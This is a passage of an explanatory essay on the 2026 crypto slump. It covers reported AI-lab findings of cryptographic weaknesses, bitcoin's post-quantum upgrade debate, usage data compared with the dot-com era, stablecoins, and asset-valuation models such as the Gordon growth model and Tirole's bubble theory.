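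Later that day, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, did not affect the post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to Anthropic's earlier papers. The statement did not name any algorithms or describe any methods.

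Bitcoin recovered from about $41,400 to $44,600 after the statement, according to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese summary of CoinDesk's reporting. OpenAI researchers also denied a claim by the investor Martin Shkreli that the company had found a way to do this mathematics as efficiently on ordinary computers as on quantum ones. An index of 20 cryptocurrencies fell about 22% that week, almost as much as bitcoin, so investors don't seem to have considered other coins much safer.

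The scare explains only part of bitcoin's slump. Saturday's low was about half the 4 November price, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). Bitcoin had already fallen to about $61,000 by 1 December, so roughly half of the month's fall came before the NSA's warning.

Later disclosures have added little. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). As of 7 December, the US government still had not named the affected methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) also cites a Reuters report that the NSA had made the AI companies stop their research on breaking cryptography. There is no public evidence that anyone has forged a bitcoin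 signature.

### Why signatures matter so much to bitcoin

A bitcoin wallet computes the owner's public key by multiplying a fixed point on an elliptic curve by the private key. This takes a fraction of a second, but working back from the public key to the private key should take all the computers in the world far longer than the age of the universe. Anyone who found a practical shortcut could sign payments as the owner, and the network would accept them.

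Most bitcoin addresses contain only a hash of the public key, so outsiders can't see the key until the owner spends from that address. But the earliest coins were sent directly to public keys, one newer type of address also reveals a key, and many people have reused addresses. Geoffrey Kendrick, head of crypto research at the bank Standard Chartered, estimated that about 2 million bitcoins sit in self-managed wallets with exposed keys, 凤凰网 reported. That is about a tenth of all bitcoins, worth roughly $92 billion at the price of 6 December.

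Banks and websites use elliptic curves too, so a serious weakness would do damage well beyond crypto. But a bank can also freeze an account, reverse a payment and give the customer a new password. On the bitcoin network, a valid signature is the only proof of ownership.

### Changing the locks

Websites can also replace their encryption more easily. At the start of each secure connection, the browser and the site compare the methods they support and pick one, so a site can add a new method while keeping the old one for older browsers, and visitors won't notice. By late 2025, about half of the human web traffic through Cloudflare had post-quantum protection against eavesdropping. Replacing the certificates that prove a site's identity is taking longer, and some old equipment can't be upgraded. Still, each company can set its own timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to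 post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, and Google plans to do so by 2029.

Nobody can set a timetable for upgrading bitcoin. Developers can write new software, but miners, exchanges, wallet makers and ordinary users decide whether to run it. If they disagree, the network can split, as it did in 2017. Taproot, bitcoin's last major upgrade, took almost four years from proposal to activation, even though it was not very controversial.

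Nine bitcoin developers announced on 3 December that post-quantum signatures were now their top priority. Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization*, promised draft proposals by the end of January 2027, including a new signature method and a new address type to go with it. They knew of no concrete attack and had no inside information. They said adoption would depend on bitcoin's users.

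A first design appeared within days, and Shen (2026) described it on 8 December in *Bitcoin developers detail post-quantum upgrade as industry giants pledge support*. Its main part is SHRINCS, a signature method that relies on hashing, the kind of scrambling used in mining, rather than on elliptic curves. The design also includes an optional larger elliptic curve, meant to make adoption easier. SHRINCS signatures take up at least about 300 bytes, compared with 64 for bitcoin's newest signature type, so a block would hold fewer payments unless users also agreed to raise the block size limit.

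New software would not protect old coins by itself, because each owner has to move their coins to a new address. Researchers at the University of Kent estimated in 2024 that moving every coin would take at least 76 days, even if the network did nothing else. Some owners have died or lost their keys, so their coins can never be moved. In 2025 the developer Jameson Lopp and others proposed that the network stop accepting the old signatures after a few years' notice, which would freeze any coins that had not moved. Otherwise, whoever broke the old signatures first could take those coins and sell them. But a freeze would mean that bitcoin's users had decided to stop recognizing some people's ownership, as Ethereum's users did in 2016 when they took back the coins stolen from The DAO.

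## Whether people kept using the technology after prices fell

If people find a technology useful, they should keep using it after prices crash, and new people should keep adopting it. One test for both booms is therefore whether use kept growing while prices collapsed. The test is imperfect, because a recession can hold back a useful product and speculators can make a useless one look busy. But the optimists' case needs evidence of demand from people who aren't betting on the price, and use during the crash is where to look for it.

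### The internet from 2000 to 2003

The figures below for internet users are World Bank estimates from *Internet users for the World* on FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The online sales are US Census Bureau figures from FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales*, with the quarters added up by year. MrWeb, a news site for market researchers, reported the Harris Poll's results for American adults. The traffic estimates are from Andrew Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, a 2002 talk about the busiest long-distance lines of the American internet.

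| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite at year end | 2,471 | 1,950 | 1,336 | 2,003 |
| Internet users per 100 people worldwide | 6.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| US adults online (Harris) | 63% | 64% | 67% | 69% |
| US online retail sales | $27.2 billion | $33.5 billion | $43.5 billion | $55.7 billion |
| US backbone traffic in December (terabytes) | 20,000–35,000 | 40,000–70,000 | 80,000–140,000 | – |

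After prices fell, internet use rose every year by every measure. The number of users worldwide almost doubled, from roughly 410 million to 780 million, and online sales doubled.

Growth was uneven, though. Pew Research Center's *America's Online Pursuits* (2003) estimated that the number of American adults online rose from 86 million in March 2000 to 126 million in August 2003, with most of the increase in 2000 and almost none in 2002. Online retail sales in the third quarter of 2001, which included the attacks of 11 September, were only 11% higher than a year earlier.

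People already online kept finding more uses for the internet that had nothing to do with speculating on shares. Pew found that the number of Americans who had bought something online grew by 63% after the crash began. The number who had tried online banking rose from 15 million in March 2000 to 34 million in October 2002.

Online shopping grew from 0.8% of American retail sales at the start of 2000 to 1.9% at the end of 2003, and reached 16.9% in early 2026, according to FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*. Its share was still small in 2003, so a low level of use doesn't count for much against a young technology, and whether use is rising or falling is more informative.

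### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The internet industry badly exaggerated its own growth. Executives at WorldCom and its internet subsidiary, UUNet, spread the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Other executives said it was doubling every three months, or growing 16-fold a year. Odlyzko re-examined the 100-day claim in 2010 in *summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, a message to network engineers.

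Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratories, showed around 2001 that internet traffic could not have doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. His paper, *Internet growth*, starts in 1994 because the US government still funded the main network then and published good statistics. The network carried about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months would have multiplied that by about 17 million, enough for each of 500 million users to watch video around the clock. Most people had modems about fifty times too slow for that and used them for less than an hour a day.

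Traffic did grow as fast as claimed in 1995 and 1996, then slowed to roughly doubling each year. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman published the slower rate in 1998, well before the crash, but investors and executives kept repeating the old one. The old rate made it seem that no amount of cable would ever be enough, and Odlyzko thought it also encouraged people to pay any price for a company that got online first.

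Even so, growth of 100% a year is extraordinary, and Odlyzko wrote in 2003 that traffic was still growing at close to that rate. So internet use kept growing quickly after the crash, even by the figures of the man who debunked its hype. Promoters exaggerated in both booms, but the actual growth still has to be measured.

### American households and crypto

The best regular measure of crypto use in the United States is a Federal Reserve survey that has asked the same questions since 2021. Federal Reserve's *Banking* (2026), a chapter of its report on household finances, gives these shares of adults who did each thing in the previous 12 months:

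| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought crypto or held it as an investment | 11% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Bought something or made a payment with it | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Sent it to friends or family | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Any use | 12% | 10% | 7% | 8% | 10% |

The share of adults who invested in crypto fell by more than a third between 2021 and 2023 and then partly recovered. Some holders say this share is the right measure because they see bitcoin as digital gold, which most owners simply keep. But crypto did badly by that measure in 2022, when people left as the price fell, and the share slipped further in 2023 even though the price rose strongly. The latest survey took place in October 2025, according to Fed Communities' *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025*. Bitcoin set its record that month, at nearly twice its 2021 peak, but a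 smaller share of adults owned crypto than in 2021. Some people who hold bitcoin through a fund may not have counted themselves as owners.

The use of crypto for payments barely changed. The Federal Reserve also cites a 2024 diary study in which 0.3% of adults had paid for something with crypto in the past month, compared with 83% for cash and 72% for credit cards. Among people who did use crypto for payments or transfers, the most common main reason, given by 26%, was that the recipient preferred it. Another 19% said it was faster and 14% that it was cheaper. Six percent of people without a bank account had used crypto for payments or transfers, compared with 2% of those with one, which supports the argument that crypto is more useful to people whom banks don't serve.

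Pew has asked people whether they have ever invested in, traded or used crypto. In 2021, 16% said yes, and in 2024, 17% did. *Crypto Adoption Statistics in the US 2026* (2026) reports 27% of men and 11% of women in Pew's latest survey, which implies about 19% overall. People who try crypto once and give up still count as having used it, so this share should rise steadily if new people are arriving in large numbers. It has risen about three points in five years.

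Most Americans have good banks and cards, so their habits may understate what crypto can do elsewhere. El Salvador, which made bitcoin legal tender in 2021, is a useful check. Its government also released a wallet app and gave $30 to people who signed up. Surveys by the country's Central American University found that 24% of Salvadorans used bitcoin for a payment in 2022, 12% in 2023 and 8% in 2024. Bitcoin's price rose almost sixfold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, so a fall in price can't explain the decline in use.

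### What a blockchain counts

Supporters often respond to surveys like these by citing blockchain data, which show hundreds of millions of addresses and trillions of dollars in transfers. These figures are precise, but they don't count people or payments.

Suppose Ana has 0.05 bitcoin from a single earlier payment and wants to pay Ben 0.01. Bitcoin's software requires her to spend the whole 0.05, so her wallet sends 0.01 to Ben and the remaining 0.04 back to Ana, usually at a new address. The blockchain shows 0.05 bitcoin moving, five times what she paid, and three addresses for two people. If Ben uses an exchange, it may move his 0.01 to its main wallet and later to offline storage, and the blockchain records each move as another transfer even though nobody is paying anyone.

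Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar tried to remove such transfers in their 2021 study of bitcoin and concluded that about 90% of the volume had no economic meaning. They found that exchanges and similar businesses account for about 75% of the remaining volume. On those figures, only about 2.5% of the raw total was people or companies sending each other bitcoin without an exchange on either side.

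Address counts can also be too low, since an exchange can hold millions of customers' coins at a few addresses. On blockchains with low fees, though, they are usually far too high. New projects sometimes give free tokens to early users, so some people run programs that create thousands of addresses and send small sums between them to look like many users.

Stablecoin volumes have the same problem. Trading programs move the same dollars back and forth all day to profit from small price differences. Some blockchains also allow "flash loans", which a program borrows and repays within a single transaction. A $10 million flash loan adds at least $20 million to the day's volume, though nobody has bought anything.

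### Activity in three slumps

Inaccurate counts can still show a trend if the error stays roughly constant. In the 2018 slump, activity fell along with prices. Bitcoin handled nearly 500,000 transactions on its busiest day in December 2017 and about 200,000 a day the next spring. Ethereum fell from more than 1.3 million a day in January 2018 to fewer than 600,000 by December. Bitcoin transactions started rising again in late 2018 while the price was still falling, but by the end of the year around a fifth of them came from one company, VeriBlock, which used bitcoin's blockchain to store security data for other networks.

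Exchange customer counts are a better measure for 2022, because exchanges check their customers' identities. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, had 11.4 million customers making at least one transaction a month at the end of 2021 and 8.3 million a year later. The amount they traded fell by almost three-quarters. Trading in NFTs, tokens that represent ownership of things like digital art, fell 97% between January and September 2022, although some of the January trading was fake. Pahud de Mortanges cites figures from the research firm Chainalysis showing that worldwide adoption had already peaked in the second quarter of 2021. It then rose and fell with prices, and dropped in each of the first two quarters of 2022.

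Household surveys don't yet cover the 2026 slump, because the Federal Reserve's latest one came just before it. But *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the stablecoin market as relatively resilient during the crypto rout of late 2025 and early 2026. About $320 billion of stablecoins existed at the end of May 2026, slightly more than at the end of 2025, although bitcoin had fallen to about $60,000 in between.

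### Stablecoins

Stablecoins are the strongest case for real use, because nobody buys a token fixed at one dollar hoping it will rise to two. Supply at the end of each year, in rounded figures from the data site DefiLlama, was:

| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $28 billion | $165 billion | $138 billion | $130 billion | $205 billion | $305 billion |

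The supply of stablecoins fell by about a third between spring 2022 and autumn 2023, partly because TerraUSD collapsed and partly because interest rates rose from near zero to more than 5%, which gave people a reason to move their dollars to something that paid interest. Supply has held up in the current slump, which is encouraging, but part of the reason may be that traders sold their bitcoin and kept the proceeds in stablecoins, ready to buy again.

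Payments are a better measure than supply, but much harder to estimate. BIS puts total stablecoin transfers in 2025 at $28 trillion. The largest American systems for payments between banks handle more than that in three working weeks, and BIS says the stablecoin total is far lower without transfers between wallets with the same owner. Visa and the data company Allium found that about $2.2 trillion moved in April 2024. Only $149 billion of that, about 7%, looked like activity by real people and businesses, and the smaller figure still includes a lot of trading.

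Two firms have tried to estimate stablecoin payments separately from other transfers. The data firm Artemis collected figures from 31 stablecoin payment companies, which by February 2025 were handling about $72 billion a year, half of it between businesses. The consulting firm McKinsey, using Artemis data and a broader method, put stablecoin payments at about $390 billion a year in early 2026, more than twice the 2024 level. That is 1.4% of the BIS total and less than 3% of the roughly $14 trillion that people spend on Visa cards in a year. But the sum is substantial and has been growing quickly, and an optimist could fairly compare it to online shopping in 2003.

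BIS says that people have mostly used stablecoins to trade crypto and, to a lesser extent, to save in dollars in countries with unstable currencies. Marco Reuter, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, estimated where wallet owners lived and found that stablecoin flows in 2024 were largest in North America in dollar terms. As a share of GDP, they were largest in Latin America and the Caribbean, at 7.7%, followed by Africa and the Middle East, at 6.7%.

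A 2024 survey sponsored by Visa and two crypto investment firms asked roughly 2,500 crypto users in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Turkey why they used stablecoins. Half said they used them to trade crypto, 47% to save in dollars and 43% to get better exchange rates. The sponsors stood to benefit from favorable answers, and the survey left out people who don't use crypto, but the reasons make sense. Prices in Argentina more than tripled in 2023, so savings kept in pesos could lose most of their value. The government also limited how many dollars people could buy at the official rate, so a dollar token on a phone was a real improvement. BIS's *The next-generation monetary and financial system* (2025) found that cross-border stablecoin transfers tend to rise after bouts of high inflation and unstable exchange rates.

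### The three tests of money

BIS nevertheless concluded in 2025 that stablecoins could not become the mainstay of the monetary system, because they fail three tests.

Singleness means that a dollar is worth a dollar whoever issued it. When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the central bank moves the money between the banks' accounts. The recipient's balance at her own bank goes up, and she doesn't need to know anything about the payer's bank. Someone who accepts a stablecoin instead holds a claim on the company that issued it. The BIS imagines a person with ten "red dollars", ten "blue dollars" and ten "white dollars", each worth a little more or less depending on how far people trust the issuer. USDC, for example, fell below 90 cents in March 2023.

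Elasticity means that the supply of money can expand when people need to make payments. Within regulatory limits, a bank can make a $1 million loan by crediting the borrower's account, and the central bank lends to banks that run short during the day. A stablecoin issuer can create $1 million in tokens only after somebody hands over $1 million. The BIS thinks a system that ran on stablecoins would therefore jam when many large payments came due at once.

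Integrity means keeping out crime. Banks have to check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, but anyone can hold stablecoins in a wallet they control and pass them on without the issuer knowing who has them.

Stablecoin companies and their supporters have answers to all three. On singleness, they point out that USDC slipped because a bank failed, and that bank deposits above the insurance limit were at risk that weekend too. New laws also require issuers to hold safe reserves and redeem tokens at face value. On elasticity, they say a payment token doesn't have to create credit, because banks can keep lending while stablecoins carry payments, as prepaid cards do. On integrity, they say police can trace transfers on a public blockchain more easily than cash, and issuers can freeze tokens, as Tether has done with billions of dollars' worth.

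The reply on elasticity is the strongest. BIS was asking whether stablecoins could be the backbone of the whole system, and a product can fail that test and still be useful. BIS accepts that they may have a subsidiary role. It also has a stake in the answer, because central banks own it and it is promoting their version of the technology, which puts bank deposits and central bank money on shared programmable platforms. The reply on singleness is only half right. Insured depositors at the failed bank got their money without a special exception, whereas USDC recovered because the government made one.

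The industry's frequent claim that crime accounts for less than 1% of crypto transactions is much too reassuring. Chainalysis counted at least $154 billion received by criminal or sanctioned addresses in 2025, with stablecoins making up 84% of illegal volume, or about $129 billion. The total is under 1% of raw transaction volume, but that volume is mostly programs and exchanges moving money around. The stablecoin portion equals about a third of McKinsey's $390 billion of payments, though the comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things. BIS accepts that freezing tokens helps in prominent cases but doubts that it can replace routine checks on billions of payments.

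### Whether stablecoins help holders of other coins

Stablecoins now let some people send money abroad cheaply, as Andreessen expected bitcoin to do, but owning bitcoin does not automatically give anyone a share in that business.

Income from stablecoins goes mainly to their issuers, which put customers' dollars into assets such as government debt, keep the interest and generally pay token holders nothing. At an interest rate of 4%, $320 billion of reserves would earn $12.8 billion a year. Tether reported a profit of about $13 billion for 2024, partly from gains on its gold and bitcoin. It spends some of its profits on bitcoin, which raises bitcoin's price a little, but it could stop at any time.

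Some coins benefit directly from stablecoins, because senders usually have to pay a fee in the coin of the blockchain that carries the transfer. The fees tend to be small, since users can move to a cheaper network. If people made all $390 billion of payments in transfers of $1,000 and paid one cent each time, the fees would total $3.9 million a year. Tron, a blockchain that carries a large share of tether transfers, is an exception. It has often charged a dollar or more per transfer, and it destroys much of what it collects. This makes the remaining coins scarcer, so holders of Tron's coin have gained from stablecoins. Bitcoin's network carries almost no stablecoins.

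Bulls also argue, much as Dixon does, that people who get a wallet for stablecoins will later buy other coins. Some probably will, but stablecoin supply rose in the first five months of 2026 while bitcoin remained far below its record, so any such effect was too weak to prevent a slump. Internet traffic likewise kept doubling every year through 2002, but people who had bought WorldCom's shares because they believed in that growth lost everything when the company went bankrupt.

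## What a share and a coin are worth

Whether an 80% fall makes something cheap depends on what its owner still receives. Suppose a share costs $100 and pays a dividend of $2 a year. If the price drops to $20 and the company keeps paying $2, someone who buys at that point earns 10% a year without having to sell. Someone who buys a coin after the same fall earns nothing until another person pays more than $20 for it.

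### The price of a share

The standard formula for valuing a share, the Gordon growth model, treats it as an endless series of dividends:

*P* = *D* / (*r* − *g*)

Here *P* is the price, *D* is next year's dividend, *r* is the discount rate (the yearly return investors require), and *g* is the dividend's growth rate. With a discount rate of 12% and growth of 6%, the share is worth about 17 times next year's dividend (1/0.06). The formula works only if *r* is larger than *g*.

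Modest changes in expected growth can change the price a lot. The multiple is 50 at 10% growth and 10 at 2% growth. If investors learn that a company will grow at 2% rather than 10%, its price should fall by 80%, even if everyone behaved sensibly throughout. The Nasdaq's 78% fall therefore does not prove that its shares were overpriced in March 2000.

### The case that the Nasdaq was not overpriced

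In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004), the finance professors Pastor and Veronesi argued that a company's shares are worth more when its future growth is uncertain. Suppose the discount rate is 12% and growth is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. If growth were certain to be 6%, the average of the two, the share would be worth about 17 times its dividend. But it is worth 10 times its dividend at 2% growth and 50 times at 10%, for an average of 30. High growth raises the value more than low growth lowers it, so an analyst who used only the average growth rate would wrongly think the share was 80% too expensive.

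Ofek and Richardson argued that internet companies would need implausibly fast growth to justify their prices. One reply is that less growth is needed on average when growth is uncertain. If a share trades at 50 times its dividend and the discount rate is 20%, the price requires 18% growth if that growth is certain. If growth could be anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of about 13% is enough.

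That example depends heavily on extreme outcomes. Its growth rates range from about 6% to just under 20%, and at the highest rate the share is worth more than 7,000 times its dividend. The 7% of cases in which growth exceeds 19% account for more than 60% of the share's value, and no company can grow that fast forever.

Pastor and Veronesi's full model is more careful. It assumes that competition eliminates unusually high profits after an average of 20 years for the Nasdaq. Because many technology companies paid no dividends, the model compares share prices with book value, roughly what a company owns minus what it owes. On 10 March 2000, Nasdaq companies traded at 8.55 times book value.

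In one version of the model, investors expected Nasdaq companies to earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than older companies did, and required shares in general to return 3 points a year more than safe assets. If investors had been certain of the extra profits, the Nasdaq would have been worth 4.87 times book value. With a standard deviation of 3.38 points around the expected extra profits, the model gives the actual figure of 8.55. That much uncertainty also implies annual share-price volatility of about 47%, and the actual volatility was 41% to 47%. Without this second comparison, one could justify any price by assuming enough uncertainty.

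The model also explains much of the crash. Nasdaq companies' return on book value fell from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000. Investors who started with the beliefs above should have lowered their expected extra profit from 3 percentage points to 0.9. The model then predicts that the Nasdaq's valuation would fall from 6.9 times book value at the end of 1999 to 3.4 times a year later, close to the actual figure of 3.5.

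Pastor and Veronesi's "Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?" answers "Not necessarily". They argued that the prices didn't prove investors were irrational, but did not claim that investors were fully rational. Amazon's price was one of the hardest to explain. To justify it, investors had to expect Amazon to beat older companies' profitability by about 10 percentage points a year, at a time when its losses were larger than its book value.

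### What the critics answered

The best evidence against them is the share price of 3Com, a network-equipment company, which can be judged without forecasting growth. On 2 March 2000, eight days before the Nasdaq's peak, 3Com sold 5% of Palm, its handheld-computer business, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, who would receive about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed that day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145, but it closed at $81.81.

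Chicago Booth's *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* describes Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler's study of 3Com and Palm. The two companies' share prices implied that 3Com's other, profitable businesses were worth minus $22 billion. Uncertainty about Palm's value can't explain this, because shares in both companies were claims on Palm. Newspapers pointed out the error the next day, but it lasted for months because traders struggled to borrow Palm shares to bet against them. Lamont and Thaler found five similar cases, all involving technology companies.

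Six companies are a small part of the Nasdaq, and Lamont noted that traders could easily have bet against the whole index. But the cases show that some buyers paid prices that no theory of future profits could justify.

John Cochrane, then at the same university, thought demand for short-term trading explained such prices. People keep cash that earns little because it is convenient, and he argued that traders in the boom similarly paid extra for shares they could trade quickly. If he is right, technology shares in 1999 were a little like coins, since part of their price came from how easily they could be resold.

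Xiong (2013) notes in *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs* that nobody can observe fundamental value, so someone can nearly always find a model that fits a past price. He therefore pointed to an asset whose value was easy to work out. Between 2005 and 2008, 18 Chinese companies issued warrants that let holders sell shares at a fixed price until a fixed date. Chinese share prices then rose so far that most of the warrants were almost certain to expire worthless, yet people kept buying them, and the average warrant changed hands more than three times a day. This shows that people will pay for something almost worthless if they expect to sell it quickly, but it doesn't show that Nasdaq investors were doing so.

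*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) mainly disputes a separate theory that Pastor and Veronesi published in 2009, in which a technology's shares fall because its wide adoption makes them riskier. Gutierrez and Ready found instead that the Nasdaq fell as profits fell, which fits Pastor and Veronesi's earlier argument well.

Pastor and Veronesi's defence is therefore plausible for the index but fails for a few companies in it. It depends on the possibility of large future profits, which a typical coin does not have. If the dividend *D* is zero, the price *P* is zero too, whatever the growth rate.

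### Tokens that pay their holders

Holders of a few tokens do benefit from trading fees. The crypto exchanges GMX and dYdX pass some or all of their fees to people who lock up their tokens. Hyperliquid, another exchange, spends nearly all its fees on buying its own token, much as companies buy back their shares. In December 2025, holders of UNI, the token of the exchange Uniswap, voted to use part of the exchange's fees to destroy tokens, which makes each remaining token a larger share of the total supply.

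People can value these tokens with the share formula. If holders receive $100 million a year, expect that to grow by 4% a year and want a 20% return, all the tokens together are worth $625 million. The holders have weaker rights than shareholders, since they usually can't go to court if the people who control the software stop the payments. The fees also come mainly from people trading other coins, so they shrink in a crash, when holders would most want the income. These tokens are the part of crypto most like dot-com shares, but they make up a small share of the market. Bitcoin, which pays its holders nothing, makes up about half of the market's value.

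### Whether a price can last with nothing behind it

An asset that pays nothing can still keep a positive price, in theory forever. In a 1985 paper, Jean Tirole worked out when this can happen. In his model, people save when young and spend their savings when old. The old sell the asset to the young, who buy it because they expect to sell it to the next generation.

1. The asset pays nothing, so its price has to rise as fast as the interest rate, or savers would hold something else.
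2. Each generation can spend no more on it than its savings, which grow with the economy.
3. If the interest rate is higher than the economy's growth rate, the price will eventually exceed everybody's savings. People can foresee this, so nobody buys the asset to begin with. As *Global Characterization of Equilibria in Tirole's (1985) Model with a Dividend-Paying Asset* (2025) puts the result, the only equilibrium in this case is one without a bubble.
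4. If the interest rate would otherwise be below the growth rate, there is room for a bubble. It soaks up savings, which raises the interest rate until the two rates are equal, and the asset can then keep a constant share of the economy.

At about $46,000 each, all bitcoins are worth roughly $920 billion, or 0.8% of the world's annual output. If world output grows by 5% a year in dollars and bitcoin's price rises by 20% a year, all bitcoins will be worth more than a year of world output after about 36 years. If the price rises by 10% a year, this takes about a century, and at 5% it never happens. Bitcoin could therefore last as a bubble only if its holders eventually accept ordinary returns, and few people buy it for those.

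Economists disagree about whether real economies meet Tirole's condition. The American government has often been able to borrow at interest rates below the growth rate, but businesses have earned much more than that on their investments, and the model has only one interest rate. The theory also allows many different prices, including zero, so it can't be used to work out what the price should be. Scheinkman adds in *Speculation, Trading, and Bubbles* that theories of this kind don't explain why people trade so heavily during bubbles. They also don't work for assets with an expiry date, such as the Chinese warrants, because nobody would buy on the last day, though this problem doesn't arise for Bitcoin, which never expires.

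Tirole applied the idea to bitcoin in a 2017 piece for the Toulouse School of Economics, *There are many reasons to be cautious about bitcoin*. He called bitcoin a "pure bubble" whose price would collapse if people lost confidence in it. He thought it probably would not last, but said the question was still open. He did think blockchains were useful.

### Payment benefits as a dividend

Bitcoin is useful to some people, such as those whose currency or banks have failed. *Equilibrium Bitcoin Pricing* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2022) treats these benefits, minus costs such as fees and the risk of theft, as the coin's equivalent of a dividend. On this view bitcoin has a fundamental value, but unlike a company's dividend, the benefit of holding a coin depends on the coin's own price.

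Someone who wants to send $500 abroad needs $500 worth of bitcoin, whether that is one coin or a hundredth of one. So in a simplified version of the model, the benefit over a year is a fraction *b* of whatever the coin is worth, and holders get the return *r* they require if

(price next year) × (1 + *b*) = (price today) × (1 + *r*)

With *r* at 10% and *b* at 4%, the price has to rise by about 5.8% a year. The equation holds whether the price starts at $50 or $50,000. But for a share paying a $2 dividend, only one price gives investors the return they want at a given growth rate.

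A coin's price can jump merely because people expect it to, which economists call a sunspot. Ordinary money has a similar weakness, but people can pay their taxes with it, as Biais and colleagues point out.

Biais and colleagues tested the model on bitcoin's history, using data on fees and thefts and lists of events that made bitcoin easier or harder to use, such as shops accepting it or exchanges shutting down. Changes in these costs and benefits explained only about 5% of the variation in bitcoin's returns. If the model and its measures are good, the rest had nothing to do with bitcoin's usefulness. They warn that their sample was short and that their estimate of the benefit, about 8% a week from 2015 on, may be implausibly large. A better measure of usefulness might explain more than 5%, but it would have to explain far more to show that bitcoin's price behaves like a share's.

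### Attempts at a number

The simplest estimate of bitcoin's fundamental value is zero. In 2015 Eng-Tuck Cheah and John Fry fitted a statistical model of bubbles to bitcoin's price history and reported evidence for that figure. *Where do we stand in cryptocurrencies economic research?* (Bariviera and Merediz-Solà, 2020) ranked their article third by citations among 438 in economics and business journals. John Quiggin argued for much the same view in *Bitcoin kills the efficient market hypothesis (now with full article)* (2018). He called bitcoins a record of pointless calculations and thought them useless as a currency.

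Cheah and Fry's estimate that Bitcoin's true value is zero comes from prices alone, so it depends on their assumptions about how a price without a bubble would behave. Later prices can't show whether they were right. Bitcoin trades at more than 40 times its 2013 peak, but anyone who believes its true value is zero can call all of that a bubble. For the same reason, the estimate is useless for deciding when to sell.

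A more ambitious attempt starts from the number of users. Metcalfe's law, named after the engineer Robert Metcalfe, holds that a network's value grows with the square of its users, because that is roughly how the number of possible connections grows. Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bitcoin Bubbles Predictable?*, estimated the power from daily data instead of assuming it was 2. Their formula was

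value of all bitcoins = *e*^1.51 × (active users)^1.69

One formula estimates bitcoin's total value from its number of users, with each doubling of users multiplying the estimate by about 3.2. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of bitcoin's total value from July 2010 to February 2018.

As Wheatley and colleagues explain, that fit is less impressive than it sounds, because any two things that both grow quickly for years will appear closely related. The "users" were active addresses, which are a poor count of people, and rising prices attract users just as new users raise prices.

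In early 2018 the formula and two variants gave a value of $22 billion to $44 billion for all bitcoins, when their market value was $170 billion. On the assumption that the number of users would keep growing, the three versions gave $39 billion to $77 billion for the end of the year. The actual figure at the low of December 2018 was about $55 billion, within that range.

Wheatley and colleagues projected that bitcoin would have 2.6 million active users by the start of 2023, although they called their long-term predictions effectively meaningless. One version of their forecast levelled off at about 28 million users, and another at more than 900 billion, over a hundred times the population of the Earth. Bitcoin had roughly a million active addresses a day at the start of 2023, and the number mostly stayed between 600,000 and 1.2 million from 2018 to 2025.

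With that many users, the formula values all bitcoins at $26 billion to $85 billion. Their market value was about $300 billion at the November 2022 low and $2.5 trillion at the October 2025 record. Either bitcoin has been in a bubble for about six years, through two crashes, or the formula stopped working. The second is more likely, since many people now own bitcoin through exchanges and funds and never use an address of their own. If so, active addresses no longer measure ownership, and there is no agreed replacement.

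### The comparison with gold

The best defence of bitcoin's price is the comparison with gold, which also pays no income. *Is Bitcoin just a bubble?*, a 2017 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, argues that bitcoin competes with gold, and to some extent art, for a place in people's savings. People hold gold partly because everyone knows that others hold it, and because its price doesn't simply follow the stock market. Its author thought the same was true of bitcoin and that this sort of value could last for centuries.

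Bitcoin has some advantages over gold. It is easier to send, and its software caps the supply at 21 million coins. Long slumps don't rule it out as a store of value, since gold fell by about 70% between January 1980 and 1999 and took 28 years to regain its 1980 high.

The comparison with gold doesn't give bitcoin a price, though, because it doesn't establish what share of gold's value bitcoin should have. At the end of 2025 all the gold ever mined was worth roughly $30 trillion. If bitcoin were worth 10% of that, each coin would be worth about $150,000, and at 1%, about $15,000. In 2018 the economist Robert Shiller put the upper limit at the value of the world's money supply and said that bitcoin could be "anywhere between zero and there", as Wheatley and colleagues report.

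People can check whether bitcoin holds up when other investments fall, as the comparison implies it should. In 2017 this was a reasonable hope. Economists at the International Monetary Fund found almost no correlation between daily moves in bitcoin and in large American shares from 2017 to 2019 (0.01, on a scale where 1 means they move in step). The correlation rose to 0.36 in 2020 and 2021.

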